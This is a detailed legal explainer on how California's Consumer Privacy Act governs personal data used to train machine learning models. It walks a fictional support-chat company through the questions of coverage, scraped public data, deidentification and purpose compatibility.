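# The California Consumer Privacy Act and personal data used to train machine learning models

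## What the law is and where personal data enters model training

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is a state law that gives Californians rights over the personal information businesses hold about them and restricts what those businesses may do with it. Personal information means anything that identifies, relates to or could reasonably be linked with a particular person or household. This includes names, email addresses, purchase histories and a company's guesses about someone's tastes. Many businesses now want to use such information to train machine learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that software adjusts on example data rather than from rules a programmer writes. The CCPA applies to this use as it does to others, but its drafters had customer records in mind and wrote almost nothing about training.

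### How the law came about

The Act began as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), which the governor approved on 28 June 2018. The bill would take effect only if the sponsors of a privacy measure then headed for the state ballot withdrew it, which they did. The Act was the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

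In November 2020, more than 9.3 million Californians voted for Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Annual Report 2025*. The measure amended the CCPA, adding rights that have mostly been in force since 1 January 2023. It also created the agency, which has a five-member board and now uses the name CalPrivacy. CalPrivacy and the state Attorney General both use "CCPA" for the amended Act, though some lawyers cite Proposition 24 as if it were a separate statute.

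Much of the law's detail is in regulations, and under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, violating a regulation counts as violating the Act. The Attorney General issued the first set in August 2020, and the agency's first revision took effect in March 2023. The agency's board adopted the latest large revision on 24 July 2025, after years of work and more than 3,000 comments, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. The revision introduced risk assessments (written comparisons of an activity's benefits with its privacy risks), yearly cybersecurity audits for some businesses, and rules on automated decisionmaking technology, meaning technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision.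 The risk assessment rules applied as soon as the revision took effect, the decisionmaking rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the first audit certificates are due between 2028 and 2030, depending on a business's revenue.

### The duties and rights

The Act gives its rights to "consumers", a misleading word, since it takes in every California resident, including employees, job applicants and people who never bought anything from the business. Seven duties and rights bear on training:

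- Purpose limitation: a business may use personal information only for the purpose it collected it for, for a compatible purpose it has disclosed or for one the person has agreed to, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.
- Notice: at or before the moment of collection, a business must tell people which categories of information it gathers, why, and whether it sells or shares them, a duty that opens the statute's text in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*.
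- Deletion: people can have a business erase what it collected from them and tell its service providers (companies that process the data for it under a restrictive contract) to do the same; from 1 January 2027, under a law announced in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), the right also reaches information the business obtained from others.
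- Access, which the Act calls the right to know: people can ask for the categories and the specific pieces of information a business has collected about them, its sources and its uses.
- Correction: people can have inaccurate information put right.
- Opt-out of sale: people can stop a business from selling their information, for money or for anything else of value, or from sharing it for advertising that tracks them from site to site.
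- Limits on sensitive information: people can confine the use of details such as health, precise location or union membership to narrow purposes, such as supplying the service they asked for.

Most of these have exceptions. A business also may not charge people more, or serve them worse, for using a right.

CalPrivacy and the Attorney General enforce the Act. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* explains that individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, and that only these two offices can act on other violations. A person who believes a company wrongly trained a model on their messages can therefore complain to either office but cannot sue the company under the CCPA. As a result, few disputed readings of the Act reach a judge, which limits the precedents on model training. CalPrivacy had 54 positions in 2025 and a budget of about $15.8 million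 for all its work.

### Where a person's data goes in a training pipeline

A fictional company sells customer-support software. It has $60 million in revenue, 400,000 Californian users and 12 million stored chat transcripts, and it receives 1,200 deletion requests each month. It wants an assistant that drafts replies in the style of its best support agents. It plans to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case the transcripts.

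In one customer service transcript, a woman in Fresno writes that her diabetes test strips have not arrived. She gives her phone number and address, and the agent signs off with his first name. The transcript contains health information about her and information about the agent, who is also a consumer under the CCPA if he lives in California.

Collection is the plainest stage. The chat window sends her words to the company's servers together with data she never typed: an account number, the time, the internet address of her device. The transcript lands in the main database, and a copy often goes to a second system, such as a dashboard that counts complaints by product. (Businesses that buy training data or copy it from websites start from someone else's copy instead.)

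Companies also copy their databases to backups on a schedule, often nightly, so that they can recover from a fault or an attack, and they keep each backup for weeks or months. If the company erases the woman's row from the live database, earlier backups still contain it until the company overwrites or discards them. Restoring the database from one of those backups would bring her transcript back.

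Next the engineers prepare the data. They export a few million transcripts, remove duplicates and run software that masks names and numbers. The software is good at catching phone numbers, because they follow a pattern, but it often misses phrases like "the blue house behind the fire station". Reviewers, on staff or at an outside firm, then label the conversations by topic and by the quality of the agent's reply. By now there may be raw, cleaned and labelled versions of the data, possibly in three different places. The labels also add new information. A reviewer who tags the Fresno customer's conversation "diabetes supplies" has recorded a health detail about her in a searchable column.

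Engineers also commonly make embeddings at this stage. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Engineers use embeddings to find near-duplicates and sort conversations by subject. Embeddings are often not anonymous, even though the numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Companies usually store them with an identifier or the original text, and even without those, software can sometimes recover much of the wording from the numbers.

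Next, in training, the software cuts the transcript into short pieces, gives the model the beginning, and compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the actual one. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual piece slightly more likely. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* measures how fast the prediction error would grow if *w* rose and *η* is a small step size. The software repeats this across all the transcripts, usually several times. Her conversation ends up as many tiny changes spread over the weights. Every later adjustment starts from the weights the earlier ones left, so the weights contain no separate portion from her conversation that an engineer could subtract afterwards.

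*Data Digesters Registration Act* (2024), an analysis written for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, contrasts a spreadsheet, which stores data in columns, with a neural network, which spreads each item across its connections. The model behind ChatGPT reportedly had more than 1.7 trillion connections at the time. The analysis compares trained models to black holes and concludes that removing data requires retraining the model from scratch. Its account of how training spreads data is sound, but the claim that a model retains everything forever goes too far. Most training examples leave nothing that anyone can extract, though a model can reproduce some almost word for word, especially text that appears many times. Researchers call this memorisation. They have also developed partial methods of removing an example's influence without full retraining,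 so "not currently possible", written in April 2024, is now too strong.

Training also leaves ordinary files behind: the transcripts cut into pieces, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during a run in case it fails. Some fine-tuning methods keep the original model unchanged and store the adjustments in a small separate file. A company that uses one of these methods can later delete the adjustments it trained on the transcripts and keep the original model.

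To deploy the assistant, the company copies the finished weights to its own servers or a cloud provider's. It may also connect the assistant to a searchable store of old transcripts, so that the assistant can look up how an agent solved a similar problem. The Fresno woman's words can then appear in a reply to a stranger even if the weights hold no usable trace of her.

Then the company starts logging what users type and what the assistant answers, first to find faults and later to use in the next round of fine-tuning. If the company erases someone's transcripts in March and that person writes again in April, the logs will again contain their data. Personal data can also enter the logs through the assistant's replies. If the model reproduces the Fresno woman's phone number in a conversation with another customer, the number is stored in that customer's log, where a search of her account will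 not find it.

### A law written for databases

The CCPA's rights depend on a business being able to find a person's entries and hand over, correct or erase them. A business can do this in its live database, and in its exports, labels and embeddings if it kept an identifier with each. Without identifiers, finding the entries in those copies takes real effort. The business cannot do the same with model weights, because no one can open a file of weights and read out the "specific pieces" of information about one Californian. The committee analysts wrote in 2024 that the irreversibility of training "would seem to interfere with a number of these rights".

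The regulations offer limited guidance on model training. Only one section heading in their 103 pages, that of § 7153, concerns training a technology on personal information, and it covers only technology for automated decisions. (Section 7100, headed "Training", is about staff.) In spring 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) took early comments on five possible new subjects, listed in its *Laws & Regulations*, including employee data and notices to consumers but not model training. The legislature has gone further in one respect. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* (Francis, Do and Gray) discusses a 2024 amendment providing that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

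The state also doesn't know who trains on personal information. The bill the committee analysts described would have created a public register of companies that build or substantially modify an AI system by training it on the personal data of 1,000 or more people or households. Trade associations complained that an earlier draft would have covered hundreds of thousands of businesses, and the bill's author narrowed it. The support company would probably have had to register even under the narrower version, but the bill never became law.

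Decided cases are scarce even on the general rules. The Attorney General announced the first CCPA case about data minimisation, the duty to collect and keep no more than a purpose requires, only on 8 May 2026, with a proposed $12.75 million settlement. The law firm Pillsbury's *Articles Posted in California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy)* describes the defendant as a provider of connected-vehicle services. The dispute concerned data from cars, not model training. Anyone who advises a company on training under the CCPA is therefore working mostly from the text of the Act and its regulations, and reasoning from rules written for other uses.

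### What the support company has to decide

The company faces seven decisions, and the order matters, because an early answer can settle or remove a later one.

1. Does the CCPA cover the company, and does it cover these transcripts?
2. Is fine-tuning a model an allowed purpose for conversations that people began in order to get help?
3. What must the company tell its users, and does it need their consent?
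4. On what terms may it bring in data from other companies, or send the transcripts to an outside firm for labelling or training?
5. Must it carry out a risk assessment before the first run?
6. When one of the month's 1,200 deletion requests arrives, which of the copies must go?
7. Does the request reach the trained model as well?

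## Deciding whether the law covers the business and its training data

The CCPA applies to a training project only if the organisation is a "business" under the Act and the data includes personal information that none of the Act's exclusions covers. Section 1798.140 of the Civil Code defines both terms. AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), an entry in a public collection of laws that bear on AI, reproduces the section as the legislature amended it in 2025.

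### Which organisations count as businesses

A business is a for-profit organisation that does business in California, collects consumers' personal information (or has someone else collect it) and decides, alone or with others, why and how to process it. It must also meet at least one of three tests:

- Revenue: it took in more than $26.625 million in the previous calendar year.
- Volume: in a year it buys, sells or shares personal information about at least 100,000 consumers or households.
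- Dependence: it earns at least half its yearly revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The statute sets the revenue threshold at $25 million and requires an inflation adjustment every two years. The current figure took effect on 1 January 2025 and appears on the California Privacy Protection Agency's FAQ page. The agency announced it two weeks earlier, along with higher fines (Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025*, 2024). The next adjustment is due in January 2027, and the agency must post it by the 15th, according to the provision as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. The California Attorney General's page, updated in August 2026, still gives $25 million, so a company with revenue of $26 million that relied on it would wrongly conclude that it exceeds the threshold. The statute's wording does not limit the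 test to revenue from Californian customers.

Collecting personal information does not count towards the volume test, which covers only buying, selling and sharing it. An older version of the Attorney General's guidance, quoted in the National Law Review, put the threshold at 50,000 residents, households or devices and included businesses that "receive" the data. Proposition 24 raised the threshold to 100,000 and removed both devices and receiving. A start-up with $5 million in revenue that scrapes photographs of ten million Californians to train an image model is probably outside the CCPA, because it has not bought, sold or shared any personal information. It would be covered if it sold the photographs to other developers, provided that the photographs count as personal information.

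The for-profit requirement matters for training because non-profits and universities compile many of the datasets that companies use. To count as a business under the Act, an organization must operate for the financial benefit of its shareholders or other owners, which excludes government bodies and "many non-profits", according to the regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that the Act might not cover an academic or non-profit group that compiled a large scraped image dataset, but would probably cover a large technology company that downloaded and used it.

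Legislative staff have misapplied the for-profit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on deletion requests, criticizes the CCPA for leaving out "non-profit organizations such as the College Board or OpenAI". This is right about the College Board, the association that runs the SAT, which has no shareholders, but wrong about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but has run its products through a for-profit arm since 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. That company does business in California and earns billions of dollars a year, so it easily meets the definition.

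The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, is a harder case. The Act also covers any entity that controls a business, uses the same branding and receives consumers' personal information from it, and it does not require that entity to be for-profit. Control can mean owning more than half of a class of voting shares, choosing a majority of the directors or having a controlling influence over management. The Foundation chooses the company's directors and uses the OpenAI name, so its coverage would depend on whether the company passes it personal information. Even that might not be enough, because the rule applies to information the business "shares", a word the Act elsewhere confines to disclosures for advertising that follows people from site to site.

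The support company's $60 million in revenue meets the revenue test. Its 400,000 Californian users count towards the volume test only if it sells or shares their information. The requirement that a business decide why and how personal information is used is harder to apply. A software supplier often stores chats for the shops that use its product and follows their instructions, and for that work it would be a service provider. But the company itself chose to train an assistant for its own product, so it most likely counts as a business for that use. Whether its contracts with the shops allow the training is a separate question.

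### What counts as personal information

The definition of personal information is broad mainly because it covers anything that someone could reasonably link to a consumer or household, "directly or indirectly". The statute's examples include names, purchase records, internet addresses, browsing history, location, job details, photographs and recordings. Information does not have to be secret or embarrassing to count, so a record that a man bought a garden hose in 2019 is personal information if his account number is attached to it.

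The Act once exempted much information about employees and business contacts, but the exemptions expired on 31 December 2022, as both CalPrivacy and the Attorney General note. A company that trains on staff emails or on its agents' half of a chat therefore owes those people the same rights as its customers. (The 2024 amendment on AI systems matters for the trained model rather than for the transcripts.)

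The Act's definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, truthful and lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern, deidentified information, and aggregate information. The Act separately exempts some medical and credit-reporting information. A developer who scrapes the web will usually rely on the exclusion for publicly available information, while a company that wants to train on its own records is more likely to try deidentifying them.

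### Scraped data and the "publicly available" exclusion

In 2018 the exclusion covered only government records, and a business lost it by using a record for a purpose at odds with the one for which the government kept it. The legislature removed that condition in 2019. Proposition 24 then added two more categories and applied the exclusion to sensitive information too, according to the history in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026). Hong and colleagues describe a purpose condition as if it were still in force, but the current text has none. A developer may therefore train on public information for a purpose its subject never imagined. The three categories are now:

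- Government records: information lawfully available from federal, state or local records, such as professional licences and property records.
- Information made public: information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public.
- Information passed on: information made available by someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, unless the consumer had restricted it to a specific audience.

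A public blog post can contain both information the Act covers and information it does not. Suppose a teacher in Sacramento writes about her own divorce on an open blog. A company that scrapes the post has good reason to believe she made the facts about herself public, so they fall outside the Act, however sensitive they are. But she also writes about her former husband, who did not publish anything, and a personal blog is hardly "widely distributed media", a term the section does not define. If he told her something and never asked her to keep it to herself, it may also fall outside the Act, as information passed on by someone he disclosed it to. If she saw him drinking, he disclosed nothing in the ordinary sense of the word, and that fact remains his personal information. Scraping software has no way of separating the two kinds.

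Whether a photograph reposted by a friend is publicly available depends on how its subject first shared it. If a man posts a picture of himself publicly and a friend copies it to her own page, the copy is publicly available. If he sent it only to a few close friends, the copy is not publicly available, because he restricted its audience. A scraper sees the same public page in both cases. The category for information made public protects a business that makes a reasonable mistake, but the category for information passed on does not, so a scraper relying on the second category takes the risk that the man had restricted the picture. Other people in the background of the photograph may not have disclosed anything to anyone.

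Suppose a hacker leaks a clinic's patient file on a forum. The hacker did not make it available lawfully, and the patient never disclosed anything to the hacker. A business could argue that it reasonably believed otherwise, but that would be difficult with a file that has a clinic's letterhead. The separate exclusion for matters of public concern requires the business to have obtained the information lawfully, and an ordinary patient's blood test is not a matter of public concern anyway.

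The text is less clear if an employee of the clinic posts the file. The patient did disclose the information to the clinic and may never have explicitly asked it to keep the information private. The category for information passed on also omits the word "lawfully". The sensible reading is that a person who confides in a doctor has restricted the information to a specific audience, but the Act does not state that a person can do so without an explicit instruction. Medical files do reach training data. Hong and colleagues recount that a person found their own leaked medical records through LAION-5B, a collection of five billion links to captioned images. One of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset held only links.

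The category for information passed on by someone else applies only if the consumer disclosed the information to that person and did not restrict its audience. Much scraped material fails at least one of these conditions, so the committee analysis of SB 923 goes further than the text when it says that the category lets businesses keep any data they scrape.

The Act does not treat biometric information as publicly available if a business collects it without the consumer's knowledge, even from a public web page. A company that scrapes portraits and computes a template from each (a set of measurements that can be used to recognise the same face elsewhere) therefore holds personal information about every Californian pictured.

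The law is less clear about a company that trains on the portraits without computing templates. It defines biometric information as characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish identity, then adds that the term includes images of a face from which someone could extract a template. Almost any clear portrait fits that description. If the first part of the definition limits the second, training a model to caption holiday pictures involves no biometric information. If the second part stands alone, most datasets of photographs contain a lot of it. The first reading seems better, because the second part gives examples of what the first part describes. The Attorney General's description of the data-breach rules supports this reading, since it excludes photographs "unless used or stored for facial recognition purposes", but those rules have their own list of protected data.

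### What one scraped dataset contained

Hong and colleagues tested how far these problems go on CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers released it in 2023 for academic research, but its licence does not forbid commercial use, and people have downloaded it and its smaller versions more than two million times. Like LAION-5B, it is a table of links and captions taken from web snapshots of 2014 to 2022. Each user runs a program that fetches the images, so a company that uses the dataset scrapes the web itself. The CCPA's definition of collecting includes obtaining information by any means, so the company cannot say that only the dataset's makers collected the data.

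In April 2025 the researchers downloaded the small version, a random sample of 12.8 million items, or 0.1% of the whole. They ran text-recognition software over the images. They then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags likely personal details, over both that text and the captions. It flagged the following numbers of items:

| Kind of detail | In captions | In text inside images |
|---|---|---|
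| Names | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Addresses | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Email addresses | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Medical details | 8,900 | 8,200 |
| Government ID numbers | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Financial account numbers | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Many of these flags were wrong because the tool mistakes random strings of digits for account numbers. The researchers therefore checked flagged items by hand in each category they studied and counted only those they could confirm. They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, as well as children's names and health details. A full name appeared with the person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity in 142 items. If the random sample is typical, the full dataset holds about a thousand times as many. The researchers estimated that at least 136,000 images in CommonPool show the résumés of people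 they could also find online.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces, but the face-detection software missed some. Of the 142 items with names and sensitive details, 139 showed human faces, and the software marked only 119 of those. The researchers estimated that it missed faces in at least 100 million images across the dataset. Users can also turn the blurring off.

These figures are lower bounds for personal details in the everyday sense, because the tools worked mainly in English and miss details that follow no pattern. They do not estimate how much the CCPA protects, since the researchers did not work out which people were Californians or which items fall within an exclusion. Some clearly do, such as a photograph of a high school student at an event for LGBTQ people, which the student supplied for a news article along with an interview. Widely distributed media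 made that information public, so the Act does not protect it, although the student presumably never expected it to train a model. Résumés that people put on their own websites are probably excluded too. A passport scan, by contrast, could only be publicly available if its owner posted it or let someone else do so, and a developer would struggle to explain why it believed that.

In the same study, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, and 19.0% of those failures came from a lack of permission to view the image. That is about 4% of the sample, or roughly half a million images. Some site owners may only have been blocking automated downloads, but others may have closed pages that were open when they were crawled. The definition does not specify when a business must have its reasonable belief. If a company downloaded the images in 2023 and trained on them again in 2027, it could argue that the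 first date counts, and a regulator could argue for the second.

A reasonable belief is harder to rely on at scale, because nobody at a company that downloads billions of images looks at each one. The company can still argue that it fetched only pages open to everybody, which is a fair reason to think that most of the images are public. But CommonPool's documentation warns that the dataset very likely contains sensitive data, so a developer who has read that warning and runs no filter of its own would have trouble defending its belief about the passports.

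### The attempt to narrow the exclusion

Senate Bill 435, by state senator Aisha Wahab, would have narrowed the exclusion for publicly available information. It would have removed the "reasonable basis to believe" wording, so that information would count as public only if the consumer or the media had actually made it public lawfully. It would also have deleted the category for information passed on by someone the consumer had disclosed it to. An earlier version, which instead targeted the exclusion for sensitive information, failed in the Assembly privacy committee in 2025 on a 7–5 vote.

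The supporters mainly objected to treating information as public when someone the consumer told passes it on. In the committee's analysis, Consumer Reports argues that anything a person tells a single company arguably counts as public under this rule unless the person forbids the company to repeat it. It says the exception "could potentially swallow the whole of CCPA", because people deal with dozens of companies and seldom have a standard way to forbid this. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, added that the drafters had written as if privacy settings were easy to understand, and that young people, the elderly and people with limited English are least able to use them. On the reasonable-belief wording, Consumer Reports said that whether information is public is a matter of fact, not a data broker's opinion. It wanted an honest mistake on this point to count as a violation, as other data-processing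 errors do under the CCPA.

Business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, answered that a company often cannot find out how information became public years earlier. They argued that without the reasonable-belief test, a company would be liable for defects it could not detect, such as a government record that an official forgot to redact. They noted that voters had broadened the exclusion in 2020. They also argued that the First Amendment protects the right to receive and use public information, citing *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision on the sale of pharmacy records. The committee's analysts replied that the law in *Sorrell* discriminated by content and viewpoint and that SB 435 did not.

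The bill's opponents are right about reasonable belief, and its supporters are right about the category for information passed on. A company must be able to give grounds for its belief that would persuade somebody else, so the test does not depend on the company's opinion in the way Consumer Reports suggests. The opponents defend the category with the example of a speaker who gives her details to a conference for its public programme, but those details would probably stay excluded without it, because she meant the organiser to publish them.

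They also warned that the bill would harm privacy by forcing companies to work out whom each item concerns. This is a serious objection for training data, which nobody sorts by person. But it also applies to the existing law, since a company that claims the exclusion already needs some reason to think it covers the company's data.

Under the bill, the teacher's account of her own divorce would have stayed public, but the facts her husband told her would have become his personal information. The picture that the man's friend reposted might also have become personal information, unless the man had actually made it public himself. A developer could no longer have defended a mistaken classification of scraped training data by showing that it was reasonable.

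The Senate passed SB 435 by a vote of 39–0. On 13 August 2026 an Assembly committee held it without a vote, according to CalMatters' *SB 435* (2026), and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no later action. The two-year session has since ended, so a new attempt would need a new bill.

### Whether removing names takes the transcripts out

None of this helps the support company, because its transcripts were never public. It could try to deidentify them instead, and its engineers propose removing the customers' names from all 12 million transcripts.

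Information is deidentified under the Act only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer something about a particular consumer or otherwise link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, commit publicly not to reidentify anyone (except to test its own process) and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. The last two requirements are easier to meet than the others, since a statement on the website and a clause in the labelling firm's contract would be enough.

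Removing names is clearly not enough, because each transcript still comes with an account number and an internet address, which the statute lists as identifiers. Engineers often replace each name with a random code so that they can tell which chats came from the same customer, but the list also includes customer numbers and unique pseudonyms. The resulting data is pseudonymised under the Act if the business keeps the key linking codes to names separate and protects it. The Act does not exclude pseudonymised information, so it remains personal information.

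Even if the engineers go further, deleting every account number, internet address, date and code and then running masking software, the text people typed could still identify them. The woman in Fresno wrote about diabetes test strips that had not arrived. If she also described her house or mentioned the school where she teaches, a neighbour could recognise her and learn about her illness. Masking software often misses such details, and Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing some personal details can make a model more likely to memorise the ones left behind. If one transcript in a hundred can still be traced to somebody, that is 120,000 transcripts.

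A more basic difficulty is that the company still has the originals in its main database. Anyone with access could copy an unusual sentence from a stripped transcript, search for it and find the customer's account within seconds. On a strict reading, the company can therefore link every transcript to a person, so none is deidentified while the originals exist.

A looser reading is also reasonable. The Act requires a promise not to reidentify people, which would have little point if data counted as deidentified only when the business was unable to reidentify it. On that view, the company could keep the originals if it gave the training team no access to them, logged every search and reworded the distinctive passages. But the promise alone would not be enough, because the Act also requires that nobody could reasonably link the data to a person, and a plain text search could easily make that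 link.

The collection would not count as aggregate information either. Aggregate information describes a group, for example the monthly share of chats about late deliveries, and the Act excludes sets of deidentified individual records from the definition. The company could publish such group figures freely, but a model could not learn from them how a good agent replies.

The company could get closer to the standard with a smaller, more heavily edited set. It might choose 50,000 good exchanges, have staff rewrite each one with an invented customer and problem of the same type, and try to trace a sample back to the database. This would cost far more than running software over 12 million files, and the rewriting would itself be a use of personal information, for which the company needs an allowed purpose. If it trains on the stripped transcripts instead, it should treat them as personal information.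 The masking would still reduce the harm from a leak, but the company would keep its duties under the Act.

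## Deciding whether training is an allowed purpose

The support company's transcripts are personal information, so it may train on them only for a purpose the Act allows. Under section 1798.100(c) of the Civil Code, as reproduced by Greenberg Traurig, a business may collect, use, keep and share personal information only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to achieve the purpose for which it collected the information, or another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of the collection. It may not process the information further in a way incompatible with those purposes.

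The section does not mention training, but it covers it. The Act defines processing as any operation on personal information, and running a transcript through a training program is an operation, as is exporting or labelling it beforehand. The harder word is "compatible", which the statute leaves undefined. CalPrivacy explained it in § 7002 of its regulations, which amounts to a procedure:

1. Identify the purpose for which the business collected the information.
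2. Check that purpose against what the people concerned would reasonably expect, using five factors.
3. If training is a further purpose, test whether it is compatible with the context of the collection.
4. Confirm that the training uses no more information than its purpose needs and that the possible harm is not out of proportion.
5. If the training fails at step 2 or step 3, obtain each person's consent first.

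Consent does not remove step 4. A business that has everyone's agreement must still limit itself to the information the purpose needs.

### Identifying the purpose of collection

A business writes its own statement of purposes, usually in a privacy policy, so it could list model training there from the start. Training would then be an original purpose, and the compatibility test would not apply. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations limit this approach by requiring the purpose of collection to match people's reasonable expectations.

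While the California Privacy Protection Agency was drafting the rule, a commenter asked it to state explicitly that the purposes that count are the consumer's, not the company's. The agency made no change. It replied in *FSOR Appendix A* (2023), a collection of answers to public comments, that the expectations test was already reasonably clear. The business therefore names the purpose, within the limits of what people would expect.

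For the support company, the date of each chat matters. If next month it adds a line above the message box saying that it uses chats to train its reply assistant, it can argue that training is one of the purposes for which it collects later chats. It can't argue this for the 12 million transcripts it already holds, unless its notices at the time clearly mentioned training. People began those chats to get help, so training is a further purpose.

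### What a customer would expect

The test is objective, so a business has to work out what a reasonable person in the customer's position would expect, but need not find out what any particular customer thought. The first draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) referred to the "average consumer", but the agency dropped the phrase. The relevant people are those whose information the business uses, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2023 version of the rule. A company that runs support chats for a diabetes clinic should therefore consider what the clinic's patients would expect, rather than what Californians in general would.

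A business must weigh five factors together. For the woman in Fresno who wrote about her missing test strips, they work out as follows:

- Relationship: someone who buys a product on a website expects the business to use her details to supply it, while the user of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect her location. The Fresno customer opened the chat to find a parcel.
- Type, nature and amount of information: a person who records a fingerprint to unlock a phone expects the business to use it only for that. The customer's message reveals an illness, which narrows what she would expect in the same way. A message about a forgotten password would weigh much less.
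- Source and method: people who give information while using a product expect the business to use it for that product, but perhaps not for a different product of the same business. This helps an assistant in the same chat window and counts against most other uses.
- Disclosures: what matters is how specific, explicit, prominent and clear they were. A pop-up that asks for a phone number to verify a login creates an expectation about logins, not marketing. A general privacy policy linked at the foot of the page does much less.
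- Visibility of other companies: online shoppers expect a retailer to give their address to a delivery firm. If the chat window carries only the shop's name, the customer probably doesn't know that a software company holds her words at all.

Together, these suggest that she expects the shop, and whoever runs its chat, to use her words to find the strips and perhaps to keep a record in case she writes again. The company could add that many people have heard a recorded warning that a call may be monitored for quality and training. The comparison is imperfect because that warning refers to supervisors who listen to some calls to coach staff, but it still makes it easier to argue that customers expect support conversations to be used to improve the service.

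The company might also argue that everybody now knows businesses train AI on their users' data. This is more plausible for a chat from 2026 than for one from 2021, before ChatGPT made AI models familiar. The compatibility test uses consumers' expectations at the time of collection, so the company should sort its transcripts by date before making this argument. People's general knowledge that some companies train on user data is also weak evidence that they expect it from one shop's chat window.

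### Whether a new notice is enough

Businesses' main objection to § 7002 is that clear notice should be enough. They cite section 1798.100(a), which bars a business from using information for additional, incompatible purposes "without providing the consumer with notice". Many commenters read this to allow such uses once the business gives notice. On that reading, the support company could update its privacy policy, tell its users and train on everything it holds. The commenters added that the Act empowers the agency to define business purposes, not to regulate how companies collect data, and that the consent requirement has no basis in the statute.

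Other commenters accepted that expectations matter but said that notices create them, because people learn from a notice what a company will do with their data and can then decide whether to do business with it. They pointed out that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and Colorado's draft rules require a test with several factors only when a company puts data it already holds to a new use.

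CalPrivacy rejected both arguments. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix C* (2023), which answers a later round of comments, pointed out that section 1798.100(c) forbids incompatible processing and contains no exception for businesses that give notice. The agency relied on its general power to make rules that further the Act's purposes, including people's control over their information. It cited research by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler for the claim that notices alone do little to shape expectations. It also rejected a proposal to let businesses give notice and allow 30 days to opt out.

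The agency's reading fits subdivision (c) better, because a ban on incompatible processing would mean little if a company could lift it by editing a web page. Businesses can reply that this leaves the notice clause in subdivision (a) with almost no function, although a business that obtains consent for an incompatible use must also give a new notice. The agency's position is weaker on consent. Subdivision (c) has no exception for notice or consent, and the agency inferred one for consent by reasoning that people who agree to a use then expect it. But businesses gain little by challenging that inference, because without it the Act would ban incompatible training outright.

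Unless a court decides otherwise, the support company should assume that a new privacy policy does not allow it to train on old transcripts. It also cannot rely on broad wording in an old policy. When a commenter warned that companies would write policies allowing any use, CalPrivacy answered that such a blanket statement would be insufficient.

### The strong link and the weak link

To test compatibility, a business judges how strong the link is between what people reasonably expected when it collected their information and the new purpose it has disclosed. The regulations give one example of a strong link and one of a weak link.

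Repairing errors that stop a service from working as intended is strongly linked to providing the service a customer asked for. She already expects the service to work, and the repair gives her what she asked for.

In § 7002's example of a weak link, a business provides cloud storage and uses its customers' information to "research and develop an unrelated facial recognition service". This is the closest the section comes to model training, since developers normally train facial recognition on photographs. The example resembles the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 case against Everalbum, which used pictures from customers of its photo storage app to develop facial recognition.

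The facial recognition product in the example is new, has nothing to do with storage, and does not benefit the storage customers. All three facts count against the storage company, but CalPrivacy did not explain which would be enough alone. If the company built a tool that let the same customers search their own albums by face, the training would be more closely linked to the storage service, although the sensitivity of face data would still count against the company.

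Most commercial training falls between the two examples, because it improves a service that already works. Commenters asked for examples of what businesses could safely do, and CalPrivacy answered that the existing examples were practical enough. It had also deleted some examples about collecting no more data than necessary. Businesses welcomed the deletion because they thought the examples threatened innovation, but the agency, unusually, noted that it disagreed with their reason. The deletion therefore doesn't show that the agency has accepted businesses' view of what is necessary.

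### The listed business purposes

Businesses have a better argument in the Act's list of "business purposes", which the compliance company Prighter reproduces. Two of the eight items could cover training:

- Internal research: "internal research for technological development and demonstration".
- Service improvement: work to maintain the quality or safety of a service the business controls, and to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" it.

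Training a model is technological development in any ordinary sense, and an assistant that helps support agents answer faster enhances a support service. Both purposes were on the 2018 Act's list of business purposes, and voters kept them in 2020. Businesses argue that the list would have no effect if they had to justify these purposes in exactly the same way as any other use. The California Privacy Protection Agency accepts part of this argument. Under § 7002, a business considers whether its new purpose is on the list, and the agency wrote in 2023 that a listed purpose "may be more likely" to pass, depending on the facts.

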